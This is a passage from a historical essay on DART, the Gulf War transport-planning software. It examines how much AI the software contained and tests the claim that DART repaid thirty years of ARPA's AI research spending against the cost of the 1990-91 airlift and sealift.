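The ships need 60,000 ÷ 2,000 = 30 days to deliver the equipment, and the port needs 60,000 ÷ 1,500 = 40 days to clear it. Because the port is slower, the last equipment leaves it on day 40. Until day 30, another 500 tons pile up each day on the docks or on waiting ships. By then all 60,000 tons have arrived, but the port has cleared only 45,000, and the remaining 15,000 take ten more days.

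Extra ships would only make the pile grow faster. If an engineer unit at the end of the queue has to leave the port by day 32, it will be eight days late. The planner can move it to the front, but then something else will go last, and the whole move will still finish on day 40. A second port that could clear 500 tons a day would solve the problem, because the two ports together could clear cargo as fast as the ships brought it and finish on day 30.

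A planner with DART could try each of these changes in turn and see how it affected every unit. But in the 1992 version, the result depended on which simulation the planner chose. PFE could account for how much a seaport cleared each day, while RAPIDSIM could only add a fixed number of days to arrivals at the port. RAPIDSIM would therefore have forecast a finish on day 30 unless the planner already knew about the bottleneck and added the delay.

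Entering a ten-day delay would correct the finish date but make the earlier dates wrong. Cargo that arrived on day 3 would really wait about one day, but RAPIDSIM would delay it by ten. The graph that compared a port's workload with its capacity wasn't available with RAPIDSIM either.

BBN and Carnegie Mellon University built PFE in November and December 1990 as a research tool, while the DART system in use at Transportation Command ran RAPIDSIM. If the wartime RAPIDSIM had the same limitation as the later version, planners had to spot an overloaded seaport themselves. Experienced transport officers could probably do that, and they could do the sums above on paper. DART was more useful for working out which of 7,000 loads would be late, and by how much, because that would take far longer by hand.

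### What was new in DART

Berliner and colleagues acknowledge that the planning functions in DART "are not new capabilities". Other military systems already performed all the major ones, at least to some extent. They write that planners lacked modern equipment: networked workstations with relational databases, graphical screens, standard designs that could run commercial software, and programs that ran on the planner's own machine. They blame the Pentagon for being slow to buy this technology when companies and universities were already using it.

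DART ran on Sun workstations with an Oracle database, both commercially available. The recommended machine had 64 megabytes of memory, three gigabytes of disk storage and a 19-inch colour screen. The relational database stored information in linked tables, so a planner could pull out the loads that met several conditions at once. With the database and the charts, one person could find and change hundreds of lines without waiting for a computer centre.

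The same contractors write that DART "exploits intelligent systems technologies" that let planners view a database graphically, ask "what if?" questions, find errors and make changes. This doesn't contradict their other statement, because an intelligent program could perform an old function in a new way. But a graphical view is not intelligent in itself, and a planner can ask "what if?" with any simulation that runs quickly enough.

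They say that the time between running a simulation and changing the plan fell from days to minutes, and they credit recent systems "such as DART and JFAST". JFAST was a separate transport-analysis program, so even in their account DART was not the only way to get the faster turnaround. BBN reports a smaller improvement, writing that the new workstations were credited with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. The two figures may cover different work, since a simulation run is only part of a full analysis. Neither source explains how the time was measured.

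The 1992 document also contains precise numerical targets, which a reader could easily mistake for test results. Planners were supposed to be able to edit and refine a 7,000-line database for a 30-day period within six hours, and a crisis staff was supposed to be able to analyse three alternative plans within two hours.

### How much of it was AI

DART's search for errors is the part of the software that looks most like a 1980s expert system. A check such as "IF the cargo can't go by air AND the plan sends it by air, THEN report an error" has the form of an expert-system rule. But DART took its current list of checks from error reports that the military's existing planning systems used. It ran the checks as database searches, and Berliner and colleagues describe no inference engine that combined the findings to reach further conclusions.

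RAPIDSIM also selected which ship should carry each load. AI researchers study this kind of automated scheduling, but engineers and mathematicians had long worked on it under other names. RAPIDSIM existed before DART, so the Planning Initiative could hardly take credit for it.

PFE has a stronger claim to being AI. It grew out of a scheduling demonstration at Carnegie Mellon, and its developers wrote it in Lisp, the language that most American AI researchers preferred. It used explicit rules to decide when a ship should sail. With one typical setting, a ship would leave during its first day of loading only if it was at least 98 percent full. The threshold fell to 75 percent by days 2 and 3 and 37.5 percent by day 4, and after day 10 the ship would sail with any cargo. Later AI research on scheduling used PFE as a model of the transport problem. Still, a table of sailing rules is simple for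 AI, and the wartime system used a different simulation.

DART itself was also written partly in Lisp, including the software for its screens. Programmers valued Lisp because they could change a program quickly and see the effect at once, which may have helped in the rush of autumn 1990. If so, DART benefited from AI research, but indirectly, since writing a program in Lisp does not make it more intelligent.

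DART's designers wanted it to produce plans. A planner would enter a schedule for the major forces, and a component called Plan Generation would work out the supporting detail and build a movement database. But in December 1992, almost two years after the war, Berliner and colleagues reported that this component "has not yet been integrated into DART". The existing software could make new databases mainly by copying and changing parts of old ones.

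They also compared DART with a list of functions for the military's joint planning system. DART fully supported jobs such as identifying what had to move and finding the limits of ports. The jobs it supported only partly, or might support, included those that involved choosing between options, such as selecting the best routes, ranking alternative plans or developing military options.

Roland and Shiman give a different impression, writing that DART "applied expert systems" to cut planning time to hours and that it generated more than one plan. The contractors' 1992 description deserves more weight on this point because it covers the software function by function, and the developers are unlikely to have put a plan generator into the wartime version and then removed it. DART did make it easier for people to prepare and compare several plans, which may be what Roland and Shiman had in mind.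 They also mention that Cross wanted DART to create dummy plans for deception and reuse parts of old plans. The 1992 description does not list creating dummy plans among the software's functions.

On this evidence, the wartime DART was mostly conventional software that AI researchers and their industrial partners had put together well and quickly. The AI programme can still reasonably be given some credit for organising the project. It brought together the money, the programmers and a manager who understood the military problem, and within months it supplied tools that normal purchasing had failed to provide. But the payback claim, which counts DART's value as a return on decades of AI research, also requires evidence of which results of that research were in the software.

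### The plan generators came later

Few such results probably came from the Planning Initiative itself, given its timing. BBN helped organise the programme's opening meeting for researchers in February 1991, when the war was nearly over and most of the work on automated planning had yet to be done.

The second demonstration, in early 1992, came much closer to what AI researchers mean by planning. Its main program was SOCAP, from SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, which had also developed the planner for Shakey the robot. SRI's contract for this work took effect on 20 March 1991. SOCAP built a plan in stages, with a human planner making choices along the way (Bienkowski 1996, *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*).

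At the first stage the user picked a type of mission, such as a show of force or a full defence. SOCAP then brought in the enemy threats and made countering each one a goal. It helped the user select the operations, the forces to carry them out and the places where those forces had to be. It then worked out how to move them there, adding intermediate stops where necessary, and calculated how long the movements would take.

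SOCAP also tracked how the actions in a plan depended on one another. If a threat disappeared or a resource became unavailable, it could identify which parts of the plan had to change. In DART, a human planner had to decide what to change, and the simulation then calculated the effect on arrival dates.

The demonstration connected SOCAP and DART. SOCAP produced a list of major combat units, and an intermediate program added the supporting units and supplies and converted the full list into a movement database. DART then checked whether the available transport could deliver it all in time. The intermediate program was an early form of the Plan Generation component that DART still lacked at the end of that year.

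SRI showed SOCAP at the Pentagon and at US Central Command in Florida, the headquarters that had run the Gulf War. The program's knowledge came from a teaching scenario at a military staff college. Bienkowski writes that the demonstrations established the "feasibility (but not the operational effectiveness)" of generating large military plans this way. SRI had also found that the underlying planner had no proper way to reason about time, a serious gap in a program for scheduling military operations. It later added another company's software to deal with this.

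The Planning Initiative's third demonstration introduced TARGET, which let planners at different headquarters work on a plan together, and the fourth applied the research to air campaigns. DART still did not generate plans. In a fictional crisis that Tate, Brown and colleagues (1994) set out for the programme, staff in the Pacific use TARGET to choose forces and develop several possible plans. Planners use DART to add the extra forces that one of those plans needs and to pass the movement requirements to JFAST for transport analysis.

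## The claim that DART repaid thirty years of research, 1991-96

Three publications from the mid-1990s make the payback claim, each in different words. In August 1994 the US Commerce Department reported in a summary that DART had more than repaid everything ARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. (DARPA had gone back to its old name, ARPA, in 1993.) A month later a report by the main society of American AI researchers attributed a looser remark to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war. In 1996 the editor's preface to a book on the Planning Initiative applied the claim to all US government spending on AI. None of the three gives a figure for what DART saved.

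### The remark attributed to Victor Reis

Reis's remark is probably the oldest version, but it survives only second-hand, in an endnote. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, write that ARPA won a "Gold Nugget award" for DART's success, and that someone afterwards quoted Reis as saying that DART "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial intelligence technology". They don't identify this person or give a date, place or direct quotation.

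The note calls Reis the "then-current" director. Reis said in an interview (DARPA, 2007) that he held the job until Thanksgiving 1991. If he was still director when he made the remark, he made it within nine months of the ceasefire. But "then-current" may refer only to the time of the award. Reis later ran research and engineering for the whole Pentagon into the first months of the Clinton administration, so he could have made the remark as late as 1993. No original record of it has been found, though one may still exist in a hearing transcript, a speech or a trade paper from those years.

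Reis's exact words would matter, because justifying an investment is different from repaying it. A general who believed that DART helped get an armoured corps into the desert in time could call thirty years of AI research justified without knowing what it had cost. Repayment means that the research returned at least as much money as was spent on it. If Reis meant only that the research was worth having, somebody later turned his opinion into an accounting claim. But Grosz and Davis were paraphrasing him, and he may have been talking about money.

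Barbara Grosz and Randall Davis were well placed to know about the remark. Grosz was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Davis was its president-elect. Their report came out of an April 1994 meeting that AAAI organised at the suggestion of two ARPA officials, Steve Cross and Gio Wiederhold. Cross, who attended as an observer, had managed DART for the agency, and Berliner and colleagues had submitted their 1992 description of the software to him. The thirteen committee members included Bruce Bullock of ISX, one of the companies that built DART, and Ray Perrault of SRI International, which had developed the plan generator SOCAP.

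They also had a lot at stake, because the meeting was held to help ARPA decide which basic AI research to pay for, and many of the people there made their living from such research. This doesn't make the quotation false, and Cross would presumably have noticed if the committee had invented a remark by his former boss. But the only known source for the remark is a document in which AI researchers made the case for AI research to the agency that funded it.

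The committee is more restrained in the main text. It credits earlier AI research with "major contributions to the DART system" and presents DART's planning techniques as an example of research that brought benefits quickly. It doesn't name any of these techniques. Naming them would have helped, because the contractors had written that DART's planning functions were not new, and the wartime version had no plan generator.

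### The war stories DARPA's directors told

Reis did not repeat the remark in the 2007 interview. In the seventeen-page transcript, he talks at length about both the Gulf War and computing but never mentions DART or artificial intelligence.

The wartime project he describes most fully is a simulation. DARPA had developed SIMNET, a network of simulators in which soldiers sat in mock tanks and fought each other. Its manager, Jack Thorpe, read about an American cavalry unit that had run into a large Iraqi armoured force and beaten it, and proposed recreating the fight. DARPA sent a team to the Gulf to collect the details, rebuilt the battle on its computers and made a short documentary about the work. Reis showed it to Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also used it "for various congressional hearings".

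His second story is about friendly fire. After an American missile hit an American vehicle, the Pentagon's director of operations asked DARPA for a way to mark some 20,000 ground vehicles within two weeks. DARPA's chief scientist designed a blinking infrared light that crews could stick on a tank. The agency found enough transistors in Britain, and a small company in New Hampshire soldered the lights together. Reis said the whole job took ten days. A handwritten thank-you note from Powell arrived the same day as a notice that the Inspector General was investigating how DARPA had bought the parts.

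Reis also credited DARPA with stealth aircraft and J-STARS, an airborne radar that tracks vehicles on the ground, though he said his predecessors had done that work.

We shouldn't read much into DART's absence from the interview. Reis was speaking sixteen years after the war, and the interviewer never asked about transport or AI. Reis also admitted that computing was the part of DARPA he knew least about when he arrived. But when the interviewer asked what he was most proud of, his answer included simulation, high-performance computing and the agency's response to the war. A program that had repaid three decades of research would have fitted that answer well. The interview doesn't show that Reis never made the remark, but it provides no evidence to support the remark.

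Gary Denman, Reis's deputy and then his successor, didn't mention DART either in the interview DARPA (2006) recorded with him a year earlier, but he remembered the simulated battle. DARPA brought some of the tank crews back to watch it, and one of them said, "That's what happened." The agency had to make a very large number of videotapes because so many people wanted to see the simulation.

Someone who had been in the battle could judge well whether the film was accurate. But the film couldn't establish whether simulator training had helped the crews win, which a member of Congress would want to know before paying for more simulators. By Reis's account, the film was valuable at hearings because it made a seemingly abstract technology look practical. It was an unusually vivid demonstration of something DARPA had done after the fighting.

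Denman testified to Congress two to four times in each budget cycle, and his testimony usually followed the same order. He described what the agency had recently done for the country, then what it was doing now, then what it promised to do next. A wartime success like DART would have suited the first part, and he or Reis quite possibly used it, but neither man lists it in his interview among the stories he told.

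### The Commerce Department's assessment

The most official version of the claim came from outside the Pentagon, in a Commerce Department report. In the defence authorisation acts for the fiscal years 1991 and 1993, Congress had told the Defense and Commerce Departments to report to the Armed Services Committees of both houses on technologies essential to weapons and important to American industry. Commerce's Office of Industrial Resource Administration produced the report on AI, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. According to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995), the department released it in August 1994 and also intended it for company executives.

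The DART passage is in the part of the summary about military uses. Commerce wrote that DART "solved the logistical nightmare" of moving American forces to Saudi Arabia, and that this one application "reportedly more than offset all the money" ARPA had put into AI research over the previous thirty years.

The officials fairly warned readers with the word "reportedly" that they were passing on somebody else's claim, but they didn't identify the source. Reis is an obvious candidate, since the AAAI committee was circulating a draft report at about the same time. But no document connects the two, and the officials could have heard the story from ARPA, a contractor or one of the experts they consulted.

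Whoever supplied the claim seems to have understood the software only vaguely. According to the summary, DART's developers built it to schedule the transport of all American personnel and supplies, including food and ammunition, from Europe to Saudi Arabia. But DART began as a demonstration, and BBN claimed only that it had assisted with portions of the operation. The planners also had to solve the problems that DART revealed. If the summary is wrong about DART's purpose, its second-hand statement about DART's value deserves less trust.

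Commerce also gave credit freely in the rest of the summary, which describes AI research of the 1960s and 1970s as "directly responsible" for spreadsheets, e-mail and spell-checkers, among other things. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, came from a business student and a programmer friend who weren't doing AI research.

Other claims in the summary are more specific. The Army and Air Force used a program called AALPS to decide where to put each piece of cargo so that an aircraft stayed balanced. Commerce wrote that AALPS had cut the time to prepare or change a load from about a week to about an hour. Commerce also estimated that a program that sorted news stories had saved Reuters more than $1.25 million in a recent year. The summary doesn't explain these figures either, but a reader could ask the Army or Reuters about them. It gives no figure for DART, whose savings would have had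 to be hundreds of times larger than those at Reuters.

#### What the survey could establish

Commerce sent a questionnaire to public and private sector organisations and asked experts for advice where needed. Thirty-four companies and 22 universities answered the question on America's standing in AI. Half of the companies and 13 of the universities chose the reply that the American lead was eroding and the country was already behind in some areas.

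The respondents knew the field, and a survey is a reasonable way to find out what they thought of Japanese fuzzy logic or European research consortia. But they had a stake in federal funding. The universities relied on the federal government for about 80 percent of their research money and the companies for about 75 percent, and both groups agreed that the funding should continue. A survey of AI companies and professors also can't establish how much the Pentagon saved on a sealift. For that, Commerce would have needed Transportation Command's records and some estimate of how the sealift would have gone without DART.

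Commerce wrote that comprehensive statistics on the government's use of AI were "not available" and that nobody had a system for collecting them. The last of its eight conclusions was that the statistical tracking of AI was too poor to support informed policy. Commerce therefore made a claim about the return on thirty years of federal spending in the same summary where it admitted that nobody was gathering the kind of information that could support it.

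#### What Commerce wanted

Commerce's main worry in the assessment was funding. It estimated that AI research in the United States had cost just over $200 million a year since 1990. The federal government paid about $150 million of that, including about $125 million from the Defense Department. With the Cold War over, Commerce expected defence cuts to fall hardest on university laboratories and private research institutes. It warned that neither companies nor civilian agencies would replace the lost funds.

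AI companies could not do so. Those in the survey had lost about $11 million on revenues of $224 million between 1989 and 1992. Four larger, publicly traded companies that Commerce looked at separately had lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million over six years.

The research figures don't quite match the warning. Commerce wrote that cuts had already reduced AI research and development, yet its own total had "hovered" at about the same level since 1990. Inflation may explain some of the difference, because a flat budget buys a little less each year. Funding was also shifting from basic to applied research, so a university laboratory could have lost money even though the total had barely changed. Still, the numbers in the summary are better evidence of tighter funding than of a collapse.

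In its chief recommendation, a modest one, Commerce called for a group of AI experts from industry, universities and government to give research and commercialisation some direction. It also argued that federal leadership was critical to the field's long-term development. The DART story supported that argument because it implied that the government had already got its money back and would be foolish to stop funding the field.

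### From ARPA's money to the government's

The claim next appears in *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), a book of papers from the Planning Initiative. Its editor was Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh, whose group took part in the programme. In the preface, he cites the Commerce assessment as stating that DART's use in the war "paid back all US government investment" in AI research over thirty years.

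That wording omits the Commerce summary's "reportedly", so a rumour that Commerce passed on becomes something that Commerce found. It also replaces ARPA's spending with the whole government's, which is a larger amount. Changing "more than offset" to "paid back" makes the claim slightly weaker, since a system can pay back its cost without earning anything extra.

This evidence is not enough to accuse Tate of exaggerating. Tate cites the full assessment, while the milder wording comes from its summary. The full text may make a broader and more confident claim. If so, Tate reported it correctly, and Commerce's summary is inconsistent with its own full text.

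Widening the claim from ARPA's spending to the whole government's made it substantially larger. By Commerce's figures for 1989 to 1994, the federal government spent a fifth more on AI research than the Defense Department alone, and ARPA spent less than the department as a whole. If those proportions held over the thirty years, DART would have had to save at least 20 percent more to meet the wider claim. It was already unclear whether a total for AI should include Strategic Computing's chips and parallel computers. A reader who saw the claim in 1996 could not tell which sum DART was supposed to have repaid.

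Tate also linked DART to the research in the book, calling it a result of "advanced planning technologies and representations" from the same research community. This is partly true, since Carnegie Mellon's scheduling work, for example, led to the PFE simulation. DART was good publicity for the research in the book, but most of that research came after DART and too late to help in the war.

### Why a payback story was useful

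The end of the Cold War had changed what the Pentagon wanted from researchers. When Reis arrived at DARPA, he asked General Lee Butler, a senior planner, what the agency should work on. Butler said the military didn't need more wonderful new weapons and DARPA could help most by bringing costs down. A senior officer likewise told Denman that he didn't need "another miracle that I can't afford". The budget for buying ships, aircraft and tanks was falling quickly, so even a successful invention might never find a buyer.

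A story about software that had paid for itself suited those listeners much better than one about clever software, which may be why the later versions are about money, whatever Reis originally said. This is only an inference, but it fits the dates.

AI researchers had their own reason to look for a success. At AAAI's 1994 conference, several software companies said they avoided advertising the AI in their products because it didn't help sales. A report on the conference, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Monte Zweben of Red Pepper Software asked whether this silence was damaging the field's reputation, and perhaps its research funding. In the keynote speech, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon also called on researchers to promote AI's achievements.

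People who have just told one another to publicise their successes may not examine a flattering story very closely. But if companies were hiding the AI in their products, the field was getting less credit than it deserved, and DART was one of the few examples that researchers could discuss openly. The Commerce officials noticed the same problem when they wrote that AI was losing its identity as a separate product as programmers built it into ordinary software.

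#### The Planning Initiative and the AAAI agenda

The Planning Initiative, the programme closest to DART, was fairly small. Tate put its total budget at about $66 million over three phases between 1989 and 1998. That is about $7 million a year, or 5 to 6 percent of what the Commerce Department estimated the Defense Department was spending annually on AI research.

The initiative, which was the programme behind DART, was ambitious for its budget. *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative* (Cross and Owens, 1995) describes a network of planning teams in different places, working on a plan at the same time with shared reasoning software. The same issue of *IEEE Expert* carried Charles's summary of the Commerce assessment, a government study that used DART as its leading example.

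The AAAI committee wanted much more than planning software. It proposed research in seven areas, from machine learning to robot perception, and tied them to four kinds of future system: realistic simulations, assistants for finding information, "project coaches" for engineers, and teams of robots. Cooper had promoted Strategic Computing in much the same way.

But the committee was more careful about dates than DARPA had been. It expected "useful, if limited" systems within five years but thought the full versions were at least ten to twenty years away. It also acknowledged that existing systems were brittle.

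The committee's main historical comparison was with computer networks, which the government began to support in 1969 and which were having an enormous effect 25 years later. It then asked which investments would seem wise in retrospect in 2019. The network example was a stronger argument for patience than DART because anyone could see that people were using the internet and be impressed without having to believe an unexplained figure.

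#### The programme that dropped out of the story

Neither the Commerce summary nor the AAAI report mentions Strategic Computing by name, although both appeared the year after it ended. The Commerce summary lists autonomous land vehicles among major military projects in robotics and vision, but doesn't mention that DARPA had cancelled the best-known one.

The summary of the assessment for the Armed Services Committees compared thirty years of spending with a single wartime program, DART. The long period makes the claim more striking, but it also hides recent failures in a total that goes back to the early 1960s. The assessment would have been a good place to compare what DARPA promised in 1983 with what it delivered, including the self-driving scout, the pilot's assistant and the Navy's more successful FRESH. That detailed comparison did not appear until Roland and Shiman's history, published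 nine years after DARPA's 1983 program ended.

Part of Strategic Computing survived under another name. Reis told DARPA that supercomputing and information technology had been the big thing during his time there, and he traced the agency's work on parallel processing back to Kahn and Cooper. He thought the Defense Department had been slow to adopt the new machines. After he moved to the Department of Energy, he used the same technology to simulate nuclear explosions so that the government could maintain its weapons without testing them. He brought one of his DARPA programme managers to run the work.

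Reis had reason to be proud of his own programme, so his account needs some discounting. Even so, parallel computers could reasonably be cited as evidence that Strategic Computing had been worth the money. They had a large user and a specific purpose, and they could be clearly traced to DARPA's research. But the payback claim was about AI, and AI's strongest link to the war was DART.

### Did the claim move any money?

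There is no direct evidence that the payback claim helped secure funding. Nobody has produced a hearing, budget paper or memoir in which an official cites the claim and then approves, restores or increases funding.

Some decisions, including those that started the first phase of the Planning Initiative, came too early for the claim to have affected them. Boehm had restored DARPA's AI funding before the war. According to BBN, the initiative asked for research proposals in April 1990. BBN's own contract to support it took effect on 5 December 1990, before the air war started.

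By the second and third phases, however, DART had a reputation, its sponsor was still at the agency, and the claim was in circulation. Someone at ARPA very likely brought up DART when the programme needed more money. But DART's good reputation could have been enough without the payback claim, since a manager who had seen planners using it during a war might well have supported more research anyway.

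Total spending doesn't settle it either. If the claim had made Washington much more enthusiastic about AI, Commerce's figures should show a rise after the war, and they don't. Perhaps the claim prevented a fall, but nobody can tell without a baseline.

DARPA's overall budget did grow in these years, and both directors offered explanations. Reis said that the Pentagon usually kept the research going when it cancelled a large weapons programme, and that DARPA's comptroller was good at hearing about cancellations early and getting to the front of the queue for the money. Denman credited the increases to DARPA's reputation and the trust it had built with Congress, but also told DARPA, "I can't tell you exactly why". Neither mentioned AI. The war may also have helped, because reviews after Desert Storm had found serious weaknesses in communications and intelligence, and Congress and the Pentagon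 wanted research to fix them.

Reis had changed the way DARPA chose its programmes. The heads of the technical offices spent two days hearing briefings on every programme, then voted between pairs of programmes until they had ranked them all. Reis drew a line where the money ran out, and each head could save one programme below it. He didn't vote. So even if he believed that DART justified all of DARPA's spending on AI, his opinion would have counted for less in these sessions than a director's normally would.

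Congress and the White House committed much larger sums for reasons that had nothing to do with wartime software. Near the end of the first Bush administration, two or three senators and some determined congressional staff secured about $300 million, by Denman's recollection, for technology that could serve both military and civilian industry. That one-year sum was more than four times what the Planning Initiative received in total. The administration disliked the idea and refused to spend the money. Within weeks of President Clinton taking office, the White House, which wanted something it could start without waiting for the next budget, found the money and told the Pentagon to go ahead.

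## Whether DART could have saved that much

Nobody who made the payback claim published a calculation, but enough budget figures survive to attempt one. By the end of 1990 ARPA had spent very roughly $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion on AI, in 1990 dollars. The whole sea and air lift to the Gulf cost about $4.6 billion, and DART arrived too late to affect much of it. If DART saved enough on transport to repay ARPA's spending, the lift from November to February would have cost at least a third more without it. That is very unlikely, and no known record suggests it. The claim is more plausible as a judgement about time saved, or about whether the research was worth having.

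### Setting out the sum

As an accounting statement, the claim starts from this formula:

*Net saving = transport cost without DART − transport cost with DART − DART's own cost*

DART repaid ARPA if it saved, net of its own cost, at least as much as ARPA had spent on all its AI work. The saving is the transport cost without DART minus the transport cost with it, but only the cost with DART is on record, and nobody seems to have estimated the other. We can leave out DART's own cost, though doing so slightly favours the claim. ARPA's share of that cost probably came out of its 1990 AI budget, so it would be counted twice if we subtracted it from the saving as well.

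The savings can't be calculated directly because the baseline, the cost of the lift without DART, is missing. But adding ARPA's AI spending to the lift's actual cost gives what the baseline would have to be for the claim to be true. A reader can then judge whether that amount is believable.

### What ARPA had spent on AI

The National Research Council published ARPA's AI budgets for only five years, 1984 to 1988. They total $735 million, or $300 million without Strategic Computing, which was only partly about AI. The actual figure for AI was between the two.

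Only partial figures are available for ARPA's AI spending in the twenty years before 1984. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. If ARPA had paid each of its four main AI centres that much, it would have spent about $3 million a year in the early 1960s. That estimate is probably too high for the first years, because the centre at the Stanford Research Institute only opened in 1966. By 1984 ARPA was spending $28.6 million a year outside Strategic Computing.

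The total for 1963 to 1983 depends on how spending grew over that period. If it grew by the same percentage every year, ARPA spent about $230 million. If it grew by the same number of dollars every year, the total was about $320 million. Both estimates are large enough to include the one large project whose budget is known, the speech research that began in 1971 at $3 million a year.

The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimates about $125 million a year for the whole Defense Department in 1989 and 1990, which serves as a ceiling for those years. The low estimate here assumes that Jack Schwartz's cuts halved ARPA's 1988 spending outside Strategic Computing, to $36 million a year.

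Prices more than quadrupled between 1963 and 1990, so the early spending was larger in real terms than it looks. The last two columns adjust each year's spending for inflation using the US consumer price index.

| Period | As spent, low ($ million) | As spent, high ($ million) | In 1990 dollars, low ($ million) | In 1990 dollars, high ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–83 | 230 | 320 | 510 | 750 |
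| 1984–88 | 300 | 735 | 350 | 860 |
| 1989–90 | 70 | 250 | 75 | 255 |
| Total | 600 | 1,305 | 935 | 1,865 |

The figures for 1963 to 1983 are the weakest, and ARPA's old budget books could improve them, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Even if ARPA spent only half as much before 1984 as the low estimate assumes, the total is still about $680 million in 1990 dollars. The table also leaves out interest, which an investor would normally want. At 3 percent a year above inflation, every dollar spent in 1965 would have had to return more than two dollars by 1990.

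The claim about the whole government involves a larger sum. The federal government spent $1,046 million on AI from 1984 to 1988 by the Council's larger count, 42 percent more than ARPA's share.

### What the lift cost

The best source on what the transport cost is Transportation Command's official history, *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast*. Matthews and Holt (1995) report that the command moved nearly 504,000 people, 3.6 million tons of dry cargo and 6.1 million tons of fuel between 7 August 1990 and 10 March 1991. Its comptroller put the cost through March 1991 at $4.58 billion, including fuel, labour, contracts and getting idle ships ready for sea. Just over half went to the airlift and most of the rest to ships. Allies also donated flights and shipping worth about $146 million, which would raise the total by only 3 percent.

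DART could not have reduced most of the early costs. In the first two months, the Air Force flew well over 35,000 airlift sorties and carried more than 130,000 passengers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into the Desert* (2026). Transportation Command sent a DART prototype to European Command in November, when the lift had already cost $1.1 billion. Another $763 million came in March, after the ceasefire. That leaves $2.69 billion for November to February, including all of November.

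Commerce described DART as a tool for scheduling the move from Europe, which was only part of this second phase. Matthews and Holt write that between 2,000 and 3,500 soldiers a day flew out of Germany from the second week of December to the middle of January. Over five weeks, that is 70,000 to 122,500 people, or about 30 to 50 percent of everyone who flew to the Gulf in December and January. The shipping figures suggest a similar share. Matthews and Holt's figures imply that about 180 ships left for the Gulf from foreign ports, not all of them European, and Congress's auditors counted 400 voyages in all. The two counts may define a voyage differently, so this is only a rough check. Attributing half the cost of the second phase, $1.34 billion, to the move from Europe is generous because that journey was shorter than the one from the United States.

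| Part of the lift DART might have affected | Actual cost | Extra cost without DART needed to repay ARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lift, August to March | $4.58 billion | 20 to 41 percent |
| November to February | $2.69 billion | 35 to 69 percent |
| Europe's share of November to February | $1.34 billion | 70 to 139 percent |

The second row is the fairest test because planners at Transportation Command also used DART, and their work was not limited to Europe. For DART to have saved even the lowest total for ARPA, $600 million without adjusting for inflation, the lift in those months would have had to cost 22 percent more without it.

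Matthews and Holt count about 16,200 strategic airlift missions, each of which could include several flights. The airlift cost $2.37 billion, or about $147,000 per mission. Saving $935 million through the airlift alone would have meant avoiding about 6,400 missions, or two for every five actually flown.

Savings in staff time can't make up the difference. Transportation Command's headquarters had about 440 people, including reservists. If each cost $100,000 a year, a high figure for 1990, and DART had done all their work for seven months, it would have saved about $26 million, less than 3 percent of the low estimate of ARPA's spending. Any saving large enough to support the claim had to come from ships and aircraft, or from the war itself.

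### How much waste there was to remove

Movement planning in August 1990 was bad enough that good software might have saved a great deal. US Central Command, which ran the war, had only a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia. Its movement database listed units that no longer existed and equipment the services had retired years earlier. The commands were supposed to share this database through the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), a new computer system that few people knew how to use. The system jammed almost immediately. On 10 August, Strategic Air Command asked permission to send its airlift requests as ordinary messages because JOPES had locked its operators out.

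Priorities also kept changing. Between 13 and 16 August the 82nd Airborne Division fell from first place in the queue to twentieth, and on one day that week Central Command changed its airlift priorities seven times. For a while the Air Force sent a transport aircraft to a few bases every hour and loaded whoever and whatever was waiting. Two airliners once flew to a base in South Carolina where there were enough passengers for only one. In the first three days of September the 101st Airborne Division cancelled 53 missions.

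Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office began reviewing the operation in November 1990, while it was still under way. Their report, *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), quotes a Transportation Command official who called the first weeks "chaotic and undisciplined". It found that ships had arrived at ports where they couldn't carry the waiting cargo, and that one Army division arrived with more equipment than the database showed. At Dover Air Force Base, rations and publications got the same priority as spare parts for Army aircraft.

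But most of this happened before planners had the wartime version of DART, and the remedies Matthews and Holt describe were mainly organisational. Transportation Command sent experts to the other headquarters to help them use JOPES. In mid-August Central Command began to "freeze" the database every day, so that only its own staff could change it. JOPES was working again by 24 August. In October, Transportation Command sent a team to the Gulf. Any estimate of what DART saved has to compare it with this improved system, not with the chaos of August.

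Planning software also could not have fixed some causes of delay. Officials told GAO that the lift ran up to three weeks behind Central Command's requirements for much of the deployment. They blamed a shortage of suitable ships and the poor condition of the reserve fleet. Thirty percent of the reserve ships they requested sailed ten or more days late. One of the eight fast cargo ships broke down and needed a major overhaul. DART could not supply a missing ship, though it could show which units would be late without it and help a planner rearrange the rest.

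Bad data remained a problem even while DART was in use. On 16 February 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the war, complained that a fifth of the 71,800 people who had arrived in the past month were not in the movement database. He called them "unplanned and invisible to this headquarters". Planners could not have found these more than 14,000 people with DART, because it worked from the same database. General Hansford Johnson, the head of Transportation Command, said JOPES was only as good as the data people put into it, which was also true of DART.

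### What planners would have done without it

The obvious baseline is the move of VII Corps from Germany, DART's best-known job. *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia*, Hamilton's thesis for the Army's staff college, argues that the corps had no contingency plan for such a move and at first gave too little weight to transport planning. When the deployment faltered, the commander of US Army Europe had his own staff take over. This supports the view that better planning was valuable, but it also suggests that an important improvement came from putting different people in charge.

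Much of the planning needed only simple arithmetic. The Army in Europe converted every load into "train equivalents" to compare rail, barge and road on one scale, and estimated that the corps would need 585 of them to reach the ports. It allowed 20 days for the voyage and worked out that everything had to be at the ports by 20 December to arrive in the Gulf by 15 January. The last convoy reached Bremerhaven at 5:45 p.m. on 20 December, and the final count was 590 train equivalents. Nearly 40,000 pieces of equipment had moved in 42 days, much of it on barges down the Rhine. Matthews and Holt call the help of host governments the key to this success.

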